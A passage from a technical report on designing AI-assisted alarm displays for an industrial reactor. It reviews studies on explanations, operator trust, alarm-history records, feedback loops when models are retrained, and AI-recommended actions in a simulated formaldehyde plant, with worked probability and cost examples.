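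Some systems use written rules instead of a diagram to explain an alarm. *ANSR-DT* (Hakim, Adil and colleagues, 2025) combines a neural network with readable rules about sensor levels and trends, and gives the operator a record of the rules that applied. But the system derives some of those rules from the network's own behaviour, so a clear rule can repeat the network's mistake. It also raises an alarm when either the network or the rules produce a high enough score, so an alarm raised by the network alone may have no rule to explain it.

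*Similar cases* let the operator use what others have found out. The Boxberg dashboard gives each anomaly a "fingerprint", made up of the model's error for every sensor, and highlights past anomalies with similar fingerprints. The operators found this most useful when someone had already investigated the earlier event. The method depends on good records of what happened and what people did, which the next section discusses. The reactor has only about four failures a year, so there may be no close match, and the display should then leave the space empty instead of showing a poor match.

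*Case-based decision support for fault diagnosis* (2019) tested whether people simply accept the case at the top of the list, in two experiments with a simulated support system. The highest-rated case usually gave the right solution, but in some trials it did not. When the ratings were prominent graphics, participants started with the top case, but they still analysed the situation and were no less accurate. This is reassuring, although people who know they are in a diagnosis experiment may check more carefully than an operator near the end of a night shift.

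A counterfactual explanation describes how the readings would have to differ for the alarm not to be raised. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives an industrial example in which one signal had gone flat while a related signal kept changing. The explanation drew the missing movement over the flat line, so someone who knew the equipment could conclude that the sensor had failed. The plot stayed readable because it showed only the signals that mattered most.

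A reactor operator in a hurry could read the written explanation "no alarm if water flow were 12% higher" as advice to open the valve. The sentence only describes what would change the model's output, and raising the flow might silence the alarm without repairing a failing pump. A drawing of the expected and actual flow is less likely to be mistaken for an instruction.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

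The clearest evidence for explanations comes from Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*. Thirty people diagnosed anomalies using an AI system of high, medium or low accuracy, once with explanations and once without. Explanations improved their performance, confidence, situation awareness and trust. But the system's accuracy had no significant effect on trust, which is worrying because operators should trust a less accurate system less. With only ten people at each level of accuracy, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

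A second experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), used simulated spacecraft faults. A basic explanation gave the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and an advanced one gave it in numbers and added detailed reasons. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanation helped most in those cases. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the reasons, because the advanced explanation also replaced words with numbers.

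*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation in an experiment. Twelve working analysts and twelve graduate students decided whether alerts about computer systems were real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each person saw four alerts with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
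|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| "What would have to differ" | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional text | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The difference between the last two rows, about 4 decisions out of 96, was not statistically significant. Both did better than a confidence bar or text alone. Text was the quickest to read, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The "what would have to differ" statements, some with sliders, took the most effort. For the reactor, these results support a short message that the operator can expand.

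The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any of the four was better than no explanation. The last column, which Rajhans calls "trust calibration", comes from a questionnaire about trust, so a higher score does not mean that people trusted the right alerts. Rajhans describes the findings as preliminary and works for a company that sells security software.

In other recent studies, explanations affected opinions more than decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued explanations and looked at them, but accepted the AI's recommendations about as often as before and were no more confident in their decisions. The study relates this to earlier findings that even a justification without useful content can increase trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025),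 people who score sleep recordings rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for their own manual scoring. One participant praised the AI's markings while performing below par, which the study considers a sign of misplaced trust.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns attacks on drones, records each person's decision before and after they see the explained alert. This is a better measure than a trust rating, which cannot show whether people accepted the AI's output in the right cases. Researchers can count how often people correct a mistake by following good advice, and how often they give up a correct judgement to follow bad advice. An explanation that increases both counts may do as much harm as good.

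An explanation can help an operator recognise a false alarm only if it differs between false alarms and real failures. The formula for checks applies here too. If "water flow accounts for most of the score" appears with nine in ten real failures and nine in ten false alarms, the ratio is 1, and reading it should not change the operator's estimate that the failure is real. It may still raise the operator's confidence, because it sounds like a reason. Before adding an explanation, engineers can generate it for a set of alarms known to be real or false and see whether experienced operators can tell from the explanations which alarms were real.

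None of these experiments tested working plant operators. Operators know their equipment better than most participants know theirs, and may notice when an explanation makes no physical sense. But they might also see a given AI alarm only a few times a year and get little feedback on their judgement. Missing a failure may be far worse for them than a false alarm, whereas wrong answers often count equally in studies. The security analysts are probably the closest comparison, since sorting doubtful alerts is their job, but they worked with alerts in a simulated dashboard, not a deteriorating physical process.

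Dix and colleagues interviewed five operators at Boxberg for about 15 minutes each about recorded anomalies, using a dashboard that was not connected to the live plant. All five found the dashboard very helpful and wanted to decide for themselves whether an anomaly was real. The study did not test whether they could, so it is weak evidence that the dashboard would prevent a wrong response. The interviews are good evidence of which information operators look for, such as alarms related to the anomaly, which they otherwise have to search for by hand.

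### Explaining the reactor's red and yellow alarms

A red alarm means the operator should reduce the load without checking first, so an explanation cannot improve that decision and may delay it. The message should name the main abnormal reading in a few words so the operator can tell a colleague where to look. The display can show the other details once the load is coming down.

A yellow alarm calls for a check, so the designer should show the evidence immediately: water flow, the temperature rise across the jacket and the pump's motor current, each with its normal range. The message could read "Water flow reads 30% low. Temperature rise normal. Possible sensor fault." The operator can verify each part on the trends. If the readings fit no known pattern, the operator should reduce the load.

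The message should not include the contribution of every sensor, because a long list takes time to read and may look like more evidence than it is. Engineers can keep the full list in the provenance record and compare it later with what the field operator found. If they find that the flow sensor caused most of the false alarms, replacing it will help more than improving the explanation.

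## Showing what happened after earlier alarms

The readings behind one of the reactor's yellow alarms may fit more than one cause. If the plant has had a dozen similar alarms and technicians traced most of them to the flow sensor, the operator knows to suspect the sensor first. Most plants already store much of this history, but in unconnected systems. Even a complete history can mislead, because there are few cases, alarms that look alike can have different causes, and a good response prevents the event that would have confirmed the alarm.

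### Which history helps

| History | What the operator learns | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier alarms of the same kind | Whether this is new | "10 alarms like this since March" |
| What people found | What to check first | "Flow sensor drifting, 4 times" |
| What operators did, and when | What is practical in the time left | "Feed cut after 3 minutes" |
| How the plant responded | Whether the action worked, and how soon | "Temperature steady 4 minutes later" |
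| Why someone overrode or silenced the alarm | Whether that reason still holds | "Silenced until 14:00 for sensor calibration" |

"The same kind" should mean a similar pattern of readings, not just the same alarm name.

The last row matters because the next shift can't see why an alarm is silent. According to the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, operators there have to remember which alarms they have bypassed, and those with many bypasses typically keep a personal list. One operator forgot a bypass until something else in the system looked wrong. The guide recommends having the alarm system keep track of bypasses instead.

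Silencing can also hide the most useful warnings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined a hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients who develop sepsis often set off false alerts early on, and staff who mute these also mute the later alerts. When the evaluation accounted for muting, the model was little better than chance at predicting who would develop sepsis (an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). A slowly failing pump could produce the same sequence at the reactor, so every silencing should have an expiry time as well as a reason.

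### Joining the records

One yellow alarm leaves traces in several places. These entries are invented:

| Record | Entry | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm log | Raised 02:14, acknowledged 02:15, cleared 02:31 | What anyone did |
| Audit trail of operator actions | Feed cut by 30% at 02:17 | Why |
| Archived measurements | Water flow, temperatures and motor current | The cause |
| Shift handover log | "Cooling alarm again, flow looked low, told days" | The exact time and the equipment code |
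| Maintenance order, two days later | "Strnr clnd" | Any link to the alarm |

*A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) lists three kinds of alarm message: activation, return to normal and acknowledgement. An alarm log typically holds only these. The operator's response is in the audit trail, which records changes to targets, valve movements and equipment starts. Many plants keep this trail in the *historian*, the central archive of measurements and events.

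Plants store records of these interventions mainly to comply with regulations, and rarely look at them again. Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues, in *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, attribute this to the amount of data, its differing formats and the scattering of information about each intervention. The medium-sized power plant they studied archives 8,000 signals and generates about 80 million events a year. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, report that data historians were built for other purposes, and that the way one gas company had recorded its data made operators' behaviour hard to reconstruct.

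Schmidt and colleagues, who work for the control-system vendor ABB, describe a way to extract the cases. Their software groups operator actions that are close together in time and compares the readings just before each group with their long-term averages. The readings that differ most suggest what prompted the intervention. The software then groups similar interventions. If the gap allowed between actions in a group is too short, the load reduction and the later return to full load become separate cases, and if it is too long, unrelated work ends up in the same case.

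Even a good method depends on correct labels. In *Monitoring Safety of Process Operations Using Industrial Workflows*, Dasani, Shah and colleagues (2015) examined a boiler start at the University of Alberta that produced 735 alarms and events in three hours. The log listed burner 1 under burner 5's equipment code, so a history panel that matched records by code would have shown the operator the wrong burner's past. The log also stored both the state the operator had commanded and the burner's actual state. A history needs both, because at one point burner 1 was off although the command was on.

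Counts of button presses are a poor substitute for this detail. Amazu and colleagues, who tested mostly chemical engineering students in a simulated plant, suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that someone has missed the critical one. But in their hardest scenario, the group with prioritised alarms acknowledged more alarms than the group without and made fewer errors. The logs in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) include a more informative measure, the difference between the setting an AI suggested and the one the person chose. This shows when someone overrode the AI without anyone having to report it, but it doesn't show why.

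Maintenance orders should record what caused an alarm, but often don't. In *Plant Memory*, Raj (2026) describes a month of orders from a rice-processing plant that gave the parts and costs but mostly omitted the symptom, the cause and the action taken. One elevator had three orders that month, and nothing linked them as a possible recurring problem. To avoid this at the reactor, the system can attach the alarm's number to any order that follows it and ask the technician for one extra entry, the cause found.

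### Two real alarms out of ten

Suppose technicians confirm a cooling failure after 2 of the first 10 alarms from the reactor's original model. An engineer who starts by treating every positive predictive value (PPV) from 0 to 100% as equally likely, known as a uniform prior, can update it with Bayes' rule. For *k* real alarms out of *n*, the estimate is:

(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) = 3 ÷ 12 = 25%

The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 52%, so ten alarms are too few to tell whether a model is nearly always wrong or right half the time.

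The uniform prior also ignores the team's earlier calculation, which put the PPV at 8%, with a range of about 3% to 15%. If the team treats that range as a 95% interval, the calculation counts for roughly as much as 80 earlier alarms, 6.4 of them real. Adding the 10 new alarms, two of them real, gives 8.4 ÷ 90, or about 9%. If the PPV is 8%, ten alarms will include at least two real ones nearly one time in five, so the new record gives little reason to abandon the calculation. If the calculation was wrong, a longer record will gradually outweigh it.

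A short record of yellow alarms is likely to mislead in the other direction. Their PPV is 1.8%, so there is a 70% chance that none of the next 20 will be real. An operator who reads "none of the last 20 was real" would have reason to stop checking, even though checking is worthwhile whenever the probability that an alarm is real is above about 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the PPV is below 0.2%, the plant would need about 1,500 yellow alarms with no real ones, which would take 34 years. The panel should therefore keep the calculated figure, "about 1 in 50", instead of showing a bare count, and use the history to show what caused the earlier alarms.

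The panel should count repeated alarms from the same cause as one event, because repeats make the record look longer than it is. For example, ten alarms in one afternoon from the same drifting sensor should count once. The panel should also mark cases from before a change of sensor, product or model, since the change may have made them irrelevant.

Raj's system warns the user when fewer than three events support an answer. Three is a sensible minimum for displaying a pattern, but it is weak evidence that the pattern is reliable. If three failures all had the same cause, the 95% interval for the share of failures with that cause is 40% to 99%, assuming a uniform prior.

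### When a good response makes the alarm look false

If the operator reduces the load and the reactor keeps running, a record based only on whether a shutdown followed will count the alarm as false. The table shows 48 hypothetical red alarms from a group of identical reactors. Three-quarters of the alarms are real, operators act on 40 of the 48, and reducing the load prevents a shutdown in four out of five real failures.

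| | Alarms | Real cooling failures | Shutdowns that followed | Apparent PPV | True PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 40 | 30 | 6 | 15% | 75% |
| Ignored | 8 | 6 | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| All | 48 | 36 | 12 | 25% | 75% |

A manager who read only the shutdown counts could conclude that operators act on false alarms and ignore real ones. Let *a* be the share of alarms that operators act on, and *e* the share of real failures in which the action prevents the shutdown. If operators act on real and false alarms equally often, then:

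apparent PPV = true PPV × (1 − *a* × *e*)

Here the apparent PPV is 75% × (1 − 0.83 × 0.8), or 25%. If operators acted every time and always succeeded, it would be zero.

Doctors have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids, the pressure holds, and the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. Models that prompt the most effective treatments can therefore look the least accurate. Reliabilityweb's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance and Enterprise Asset Management Systems (EAM)* notes a related difficulty for maintenance engineers, which is that good maintenance reduces the failure data available for later decisions.

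Estimating the PPV from the ignored alarms alone gives the right answer in the table only because these invented operators ignore alarms at random. Real operators tend to ignore the alarms they think are false, and if they are usually right, the estimate will be lower than the model's true PPV.

Acting on a false alarm can also make it look true. If a needless load reduction upsets another unit and shuts the reactor down, the record contains an alarm followed by a shutdown. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a more serious version, in which doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts death, the patients die, and the deaths seem to confirm the prediction.

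The best remedy at the reactor is to judge each alarm by the cause people found, not by whether a shutdown followed. Finding a seized pump confirms the alarm even if the operator prevented the shutdown. Sometimes people won't find a cause, for instance because a sticking valve freed itself when the operator cut the feed. Engineers can then use the recorded readings to simulate what would have happened without the load reduction and check whether the reactor would have reached 95°C. If the simulation is inconclusive, the correct entry is "prevented or unknown".

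This also matters when engineers retrain the model. If operators nearly always cut the feed when water flow fell, the record will show few shutdowns after falling flow. A new model trained on that record to predict shutdowns would predict little risk from falling flow and raise fewer alarms. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) compare this to concluding that vaccination is unnecessary because few vaccinated people catch influenza. They prove that repeated retraining can make predictions swing between two values indefinitely, because each model learns from the responses to the previous one.

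One of their remedies is to keep a group of cases in which nobody acts on the prediction. At the reactor, this would mean withholding real warnings, and each one withheld could cost up to £1 million. Training the model on confirmed causes and including the load reduction among its inputs would cost less.

### When the closest case is the wrong one

*Case-based reasoning* systems search for past situations that resemble the present one and offer the solutions used in them. *Contribution of Case Based Reasoning (CBR)* (2012), on railway accidents, states the underlying assumption that if two situations are similar enough, what was true of the first is also true of the second. It is difficult to decide which similarities count.

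Suppose the reactor's past alarm most similar to today's came on 14 March, when a strainer blocked and the operator switched to a spare. Today the water flow and temperatures follow almost the same curves, but the cause is a valve that has drifted shut. Switching strainers would waste several minutes. If the plant didn't install the valve's position sensor until May, the search can't compare valve positions, because the March record has none.

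*Data in context* (2021) suggests searching past cases by causal chain as well as by surface features. In its example from a chocolate factory, heat soils a conveyor, the soiling pushes bars out of place, and the displaced bars break. A search by causal chain could find a useful case with different visible symptoms. At the reactor, this would mean grouping cases by what reduced the water flow, which is possible only where someone has recorded the cause.

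An experiment with doctors shows that an earlier case can mislead when a new one resembles it. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, asked 91 hospital residents in Brazil to judge a written case with a given diagnosis, then to diagnose new cases, some of which resembled the first but had a different cause. Residents without special training scored 0.24 out of 1 on the similar cases and 0.41 on the others. Residents who had practised a week earlier on the features that separate such diseases scored 0.40 on the similar cases and 0.36 on the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

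This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which people started with the top-rated case but still analysed the situation. The results may differ because those participants knew they were assessing retrieved cases, whereas the residents believed the two parts of their session were separate studies. An operator who sees a case labelled as a past event may therefore be more careful than the residents, though perhaps not with only a few minutes left.

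The residents' training suggests that the panel should show, beside the closest case, the reading that would distinguish its cause from the main alternative, for example, "14 March, strainer blocked. Different today: valve 40% open, no record for March." Where two causes are plausible, it should show one case of each. Mamede and colleagues trained people beforehand and did not test help at the moment of decision, so it is unknown whether a display can have the same effect.

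### Assistants that search plant records

Language models can answer questions about abbreviated notes, and several groups are building assistants that draw on plant history. *Integration of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge Access* (2026) proposes one for the ELBE accelerator in Germany that would search logbooks, archived settings and shutdown reports and link its answers to their sources. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) aims to reduce the impact of common false alarms by retrieving engineers' notes on earlier ones. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant uses language models to analyse site-specific knowledge, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). The published pilot results don't show whether that knowledge improved decisions.

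Raj reports the most detailed measurements. On 400 artificial work orders, Raj's system, which relies mainly on written rules, named the most common cause correctly for 82% of 28 recurring failures, compared with 54% using the cause column alone. The rules identified the type of failure correctly in 89% of orders, compared with 55% for a language model alone. When Raj let the model overrule the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the history because the model had classified them as planned work. Raj now uses the model only to fill gaps and flag disagreements for a person to review. Raj expects lower accuracy on real records because the same program generated both the orders and the correct answers.

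*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that retrieved text can be irrelevant or contradictory and confuse the model. It describes language models as most useful in control rooms as a backup assistant. At the reactor, engineers would probably benefit most from using an assistant to sort old records before an alarm, when they have time to check its work.

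None of these projects reports a controlled test of whether the history improves operators' decisions. The case for a history panel rests on interviews, experiments with students and doctors, and the arithmetic above.

### A history panel for the reactor

The panel needs outcome categories that keep prevented failures apart from false alarms.

| Outcome | When to use it | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
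| Cooling failure confirmed | Someone found the fault, or the reactor overheated from lost cooling | Real |
| Sensor or data fault | The cooling was sound but an input to the model was wrong | False, with a repair needed |
| Nothing wrong | An inspection ruled out both kinds of fault | False |
| Prevented or unknown | Someone acted and found no cause, or nobody looked | Separately |
| Awaiting review | Maintenance has not reported yet | Not yet |

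Suppose the last 10 yellow alarms with the current pattern include 2 confirmed failures, 4 sensor faults, 1 case with nothing wrong and 3 that were prevented or unknown. Between 2 and 5 of these alarms were real. Leaving out those last 3 would give 2 out of 7, and counting them as false would give 2 out of 10. Either figure would hide the uncertainty, so the panel should show all four counts. The 4 sensor faults are a reason for the operator to compare the flow with the motor current first, and for the engineers to replace the sensor.

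Such a record should also prompt engineers to review the PPV for this pattern. If the PPV were 1.8%, only about one in 75 runs of ten alarms would include two or more real ones.

The system can fill in most of the panel from the logs. When operators silence or override an alarm, they should only have to choose from a short list of reasons, such as "sensor under repair" or "known startup effect", with room for a note. A technician enters the cause found, and an engineer assigns the outcome within a few days. The panel should leave out operators' names. Dasani and colleagues note that event logs can identify operators who depart from procedure. People who expect the record to be used against them have a reason to enter an answer that protects them instead of the true one.

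For a yellow alarm, the operator needs only the counts, the closest past case and its main difference from this one, and any silencing still in force. For a red alarm, the panel should stay closed until the operator has reduced the load. It can then show how soon the temperature steadied after earlier reductions, so the operator can tell whether this one is working.

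## Recommending an action

The history panel shows the reactor operator what colleagues did after earlier alarms. A designer can also have the alarm recommend an action, such as cutting the feed by 30%. In a simulator experiment with 92 people, such recommendations helped participants handle simpler faults faster, but the researchers found no clear benefit in an alarm flood. They report no test of wrong recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether people would notice one.

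### State, procedure or action

The display can show the state of the plant alone, open the relevant procedure, or recommend a specific action with values. The times below are invented.

| Design | Example at the reactor | Time to choose a response | What the operator may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant state only | Heat removed, heat produced and time left | 4 minutes | Which response the engineers planned |
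| Relevant procedure | Steps for lost cooling open beside the alarm | 2 minutes | Whether another procedure fits better |
| Specific action | "Cut the feed by 30%" | 15 seconds | Which cause the advice assumes, and when it would do harm |

With 12 minutes left before shutdown, the operator has 9 minutes to notice the alarm, check it and decide what to do, so any of the three designs can work. With 5 minutes left, the operator has only 2 minutes. That is too little time to work out a response from the trends, and reading a procedure would take all of it. Only the design that recommends a specific action leaves the operator a minute to look at a trend.

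The faster designs save time by skipping some of the operator's reasoning, like the shortcuts on the decision ladder.

A procedure can keep some of the reasoning behind a recommended action. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-step procedure for low tank pressure. The first two steps look for the fault, the next two correct the pressure, and the last two check the result. An instruction that gives only the correction omits the steps in which the operator would discover a wrong diagnosis or a failed response.

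Finding the right procedure can be difficult. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* summarises a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for abnormal events at a nuclear plant. The software reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

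In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues tested three kinds of support in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff, averaging 25 years old. They trained for 30 to 45 minutes on the process and its procedures. The researchers assigned 23 to each of four groups and analysed the results of 87.

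| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI advice | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No | 22 |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No | 23 |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No | 21 |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes | 21 |

The researchers compared neighbouring groups because each group had one more kind of support than the group before it. Every group had procedures of some kind, so the experiment did not test a display of the plant's state alone.

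Everyone worked through three scenarios in the same order, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime to hold the pressure.
3. A temperature controller in the heat recovery section fails, which sets off an alarm flood. Only a colleague in the plant can repair the fault, so the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating until minute 18.

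### How the software chose its advice

The software combined two models. The first was an *influence diagram*, a network that links possible faults, readings, actions and the value of each outcome. Its developers built it from expert knowledge, including the physical equations of the plant. The diagram uses the readings to estimate the probability of each fault, and then calculates for every action:

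expected value of an action = sum, over all possible faults, of (probability of the fault × value of taking the action if that fault is present)

The software recommends the action with the highest expected value. For example, a red alarm at the reactor has a 75% chance of being real. Cutting the feed costs £20,000 whether or not the cooling is failing. Doing nothing costs £1,020,000 if the cooling is failing and nothing otherwise, which averages £765,000, so the software would recommend cutting the feed. The diagram in the experiment was *dynamic*, meaning that it repeated the network for successive moments and could project a limited number of steps ahead.

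Once the diagram had identified a fault, the screen showed only the steps of the procedure that applied. Some steps needed an exact number, such as how far to open the nitrogen valve, and a second model supplied it. This model had learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to improve a score that fell as the readings moved away from their targets. Each type of fault had its own model, which the diagram switched on when it identified that fault.

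The diagram represented values as ranges, and the developers used those ranges as a safety check. If the second model's number fell outside the diagram's range, the operator saw only the range.

This check can catch a number that doesn't fit the diagnosis, but it gives little protection against a wrong diagnosis, because the range and the number then both apply to the wrong fault. The score measures only how close the readings are to their targets. It doesn't penalize recommendations that upset another unit or require the operator to make constant adjustments.

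### What each kind of support changed

| Support added | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 (alarm flood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority colours | Fewer alarms | No significant difference | Fewer errors (p = 0.034) |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response (p = 0.029) | Fewer poor results, but also fewer of the best (p = 0.045) | No significant difference in errors (p = 0.555) |
| AI advice | Faster recovery and fewer alarms | Faster recovery, fewer alarms and less serious consequences | No significant difference in errors (p = 0.176) |

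In the alarm flood, the group with alarms coloured by priority let the reactor temperature reach its highest alarm less often than the group with all-white alarms. This result is only suggestive, because comparing the groups involved 31 tests, and chance alone would produce one or two results below p = 0.05.

Amazu and colleagues also report longer response times in the group with coloured alarms (p = 0.002). In the third scenario, however, they defined "response time" as the time of the last action before the temperature spiked, and also called it survival time, so a longer time could mean participants kept the reactor under control for longer.

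*On-screen procedures* brought little improvement over paper. Participants still had to choose a section of the plant and then an alarm before the steps appeared. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about procedures that open automatically, which would save more searching.

*AI advice* made participants react and recover faster in the first two scenarios, but it did not significantly change the failure rate in any scenario. In the first scenario, nearly everyone succeeded with or without it.

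The advice may not fully explain the faster recovery. The software could detect a fault and display its advice before the first alarm, while the other groups had to wait for the alarm or spot the fault themselves. A fifth group with the early warning but no recommended action would have shown how much each contributed. The AI group's better "overall performance" in these scenarios is not separate evidence, because the researchers graded it by recovery time.

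For the alarm flood, two statistical models in the same paper give conflicting estimates of how likely each group was to succeed:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in one row and first in the other. The regression seems to treat the group number as a quantity, so each step from one group to the next has the same effect. Its estimates therefore tend to rise or fall steadily across the groups, which makes it hard for group 2 to rank first. The Bayesian network can give each group its own success rate, so its estimates are probably more reliable. By either estimate, though, more than half of the AI group failed.

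### Why the advice helped less in the alarm flood

The recommended value was hard to follow. When the researchers let the reinforcement-learning model control the reactor temperature, its settings swung up and down continually. A person who is also dealing with dozens of alarms cannot keep up with such adjustments, although software can. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* reports that the gap between the recommended setting and the one people chose grew during the alarm flood.

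The paper suggests that in such cases either the software makes the adjustments after the operator approves, or the operator handles the fault without trying to follow the numbers exactly. Designers could also recommend one setting and hold it long enough for the operator to see its effect.

The participants also had trouble following advice from a person. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that a supervisor told participants in the third scenario to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none did. More accurate advice would not have solved this, because the other alarms kept distracting them.

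### Whether people understood the plant better

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, a companion analysis of 47 participants, compares people who had on-screen procedures with people who also had the AI advice. The abstract and conclusion report better situation awareness with the advice, but the introduction warns of reduced awareness and over-reliance.

The results are closer to the warning. On average, the AI group worked faster and found the task less demanding, but scored lower on both measures of situation awareness. These averages come from a chart without significance tests, and both awareness measures have problems.

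The first measure is a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. Its usual formula is:

awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

The companion paper gives only "demand minus supply" as the formula for the score. If the researchers calculated it that way, a lower score would be better, because it would mean people had more attention to spare.

For the second measure, researchers asked questions during each scenario and scored the answers. Participants outside the AI group had to explain which alarm to verify first and why it had sounded. In the AI group, some questions were instead about the advice, such as whether it was clear what to do and why, and the first question could come at minute 2 rather than around minute 6. A difference in scores may therefore reflect the different questions and timing.

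The experiment thus provides only weak evidence that AI advice reduced awareness, and none that it improved it. It also did not measure over-reliance, because the researchers treated the software's advice as the best available, so following it closely counted as good performance. To measure over-reliance, they would have needed to give some wrong advice and count how many people followed it.

The two analyses very likely share participants, although neither paper states whether they do. They used the same simulator and scenarios and refer to the same published data set, and the 47 people had the same support as groups 3 and 4. The two papers should therefore be counted as one experiment.

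### When the advice and the procedure seem to disagree

Many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI's advice only when they had no time to read a full procedure. Amazu and colleagues observed that several participants did not notice the advice at first, and some skipped crucial steps while using it. Others tried to follow the advice and the procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the advice.

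The advice and the procedure probably conflicted only in presentation, since the advice was a shortened version of the procedure. A designer can avoid this by showing one procedure, with the recommended step highlighted and the value written into it. The operator can then see which steps the software has skipped.

Amazu and colleagues also noted that participants opened the wrong procedure after misreading an alarm's name, lost time when one procedure referred them to another, and did not know how long to wait after an action. The researchers recommend that double-clicking an alarm open the right procedure, that the display and procedures use the same names, and that the procedures give exact waiting times. They also recommend feedback after each action, because participants who could not tell whether a step had worked sometimes abandoned the correct response.

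### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Amazu and colleagues advise designers to hide the AI's recommendation at first. Operators would rely on their own expertise and open the advice only if they could not resolve the situation. The researchers based this guideline on watching participants and did not test it.

The argument for hiding the advice until the operator opens it is that operators can form their own opinion first and then compare it with the advice. If the two disagree, the operator knows that at least one is wrong. The operator also gets practice in diagnosing faults. But hiding the advice would lose some of the speed gained in the experiment, and people who overlooked the advice when it was on the screen might never open it.

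At the reactor, the operator's first opinion would rarely change the right response. Suppose a quick judgement of whether an alarm is real is correct 80% of the time. If the operator thinks a red alarm is false, the chance of a real failure falls from 75% to about 43% by Bayes' rule, still far above the 2% action threshold. For a yellow alarm, the chance becomes about 7% if the operator thinks it is real and 0.5% if not. At either probability, checking the heat trend is the best response.

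The reactor alarm should therefore show its recommendation at once. Asking the operator for a judgement first makes more sense in simulator training, where a delay does no harm, and for decisions with several plausible causes and plenty of time. A plant that wants to use this approach during live alarms should first compare it with immediate advice, including in cases where the advice is wrong.

### Showing what several actions would do

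An influence diagram calculates a value for every action, so the display could show several actions with their values instead of only the best one. The table does this for the reactor, with values that include the cost of the action and of any shutdown that follows. The values assume that starting the standby pump costs £1,000 and prevents a shutdown in the 60% of real failures caused by the main pump.

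| Action | Average cost after a red alarm | Average cost after a yellow alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £765,000 | £18,000 |
| Start the standby pump only | £307,000 | £8,000 |
| Check the heat trend, and cut the feed if it confirms the failure | £53,000 | £3,000 |
| Cut the feed at once | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Unlike a single instruction, the comparison lets the operator weigh the alternatives. After a red alarm, relying on the standby pump alone costs 15 times as much on average as cutting the feed, though it is tempting because it doesn't reduce production. If a colleague has just confirmed that the main pump has stopped, that cost difference no longer holds, and the operator may be right to start the standby pump and leave the feed alone.

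However, a menu of options takes time to read, and the accuracy of its figures depends on the probabilities used to calculate them. Participants in the formaldehyde experiment received only one recommended course of action, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether comparing options improves decisions. Several plans suit a tool like GridOptions, whose users can plan hours ahead. When operators have only minutes to act, the reactor display should show the best action and at most one alternative, with the condition that would make the alternative better, such as "If the main pump has stopped, start the standby pump."

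### A recommendation for the reactor alarm

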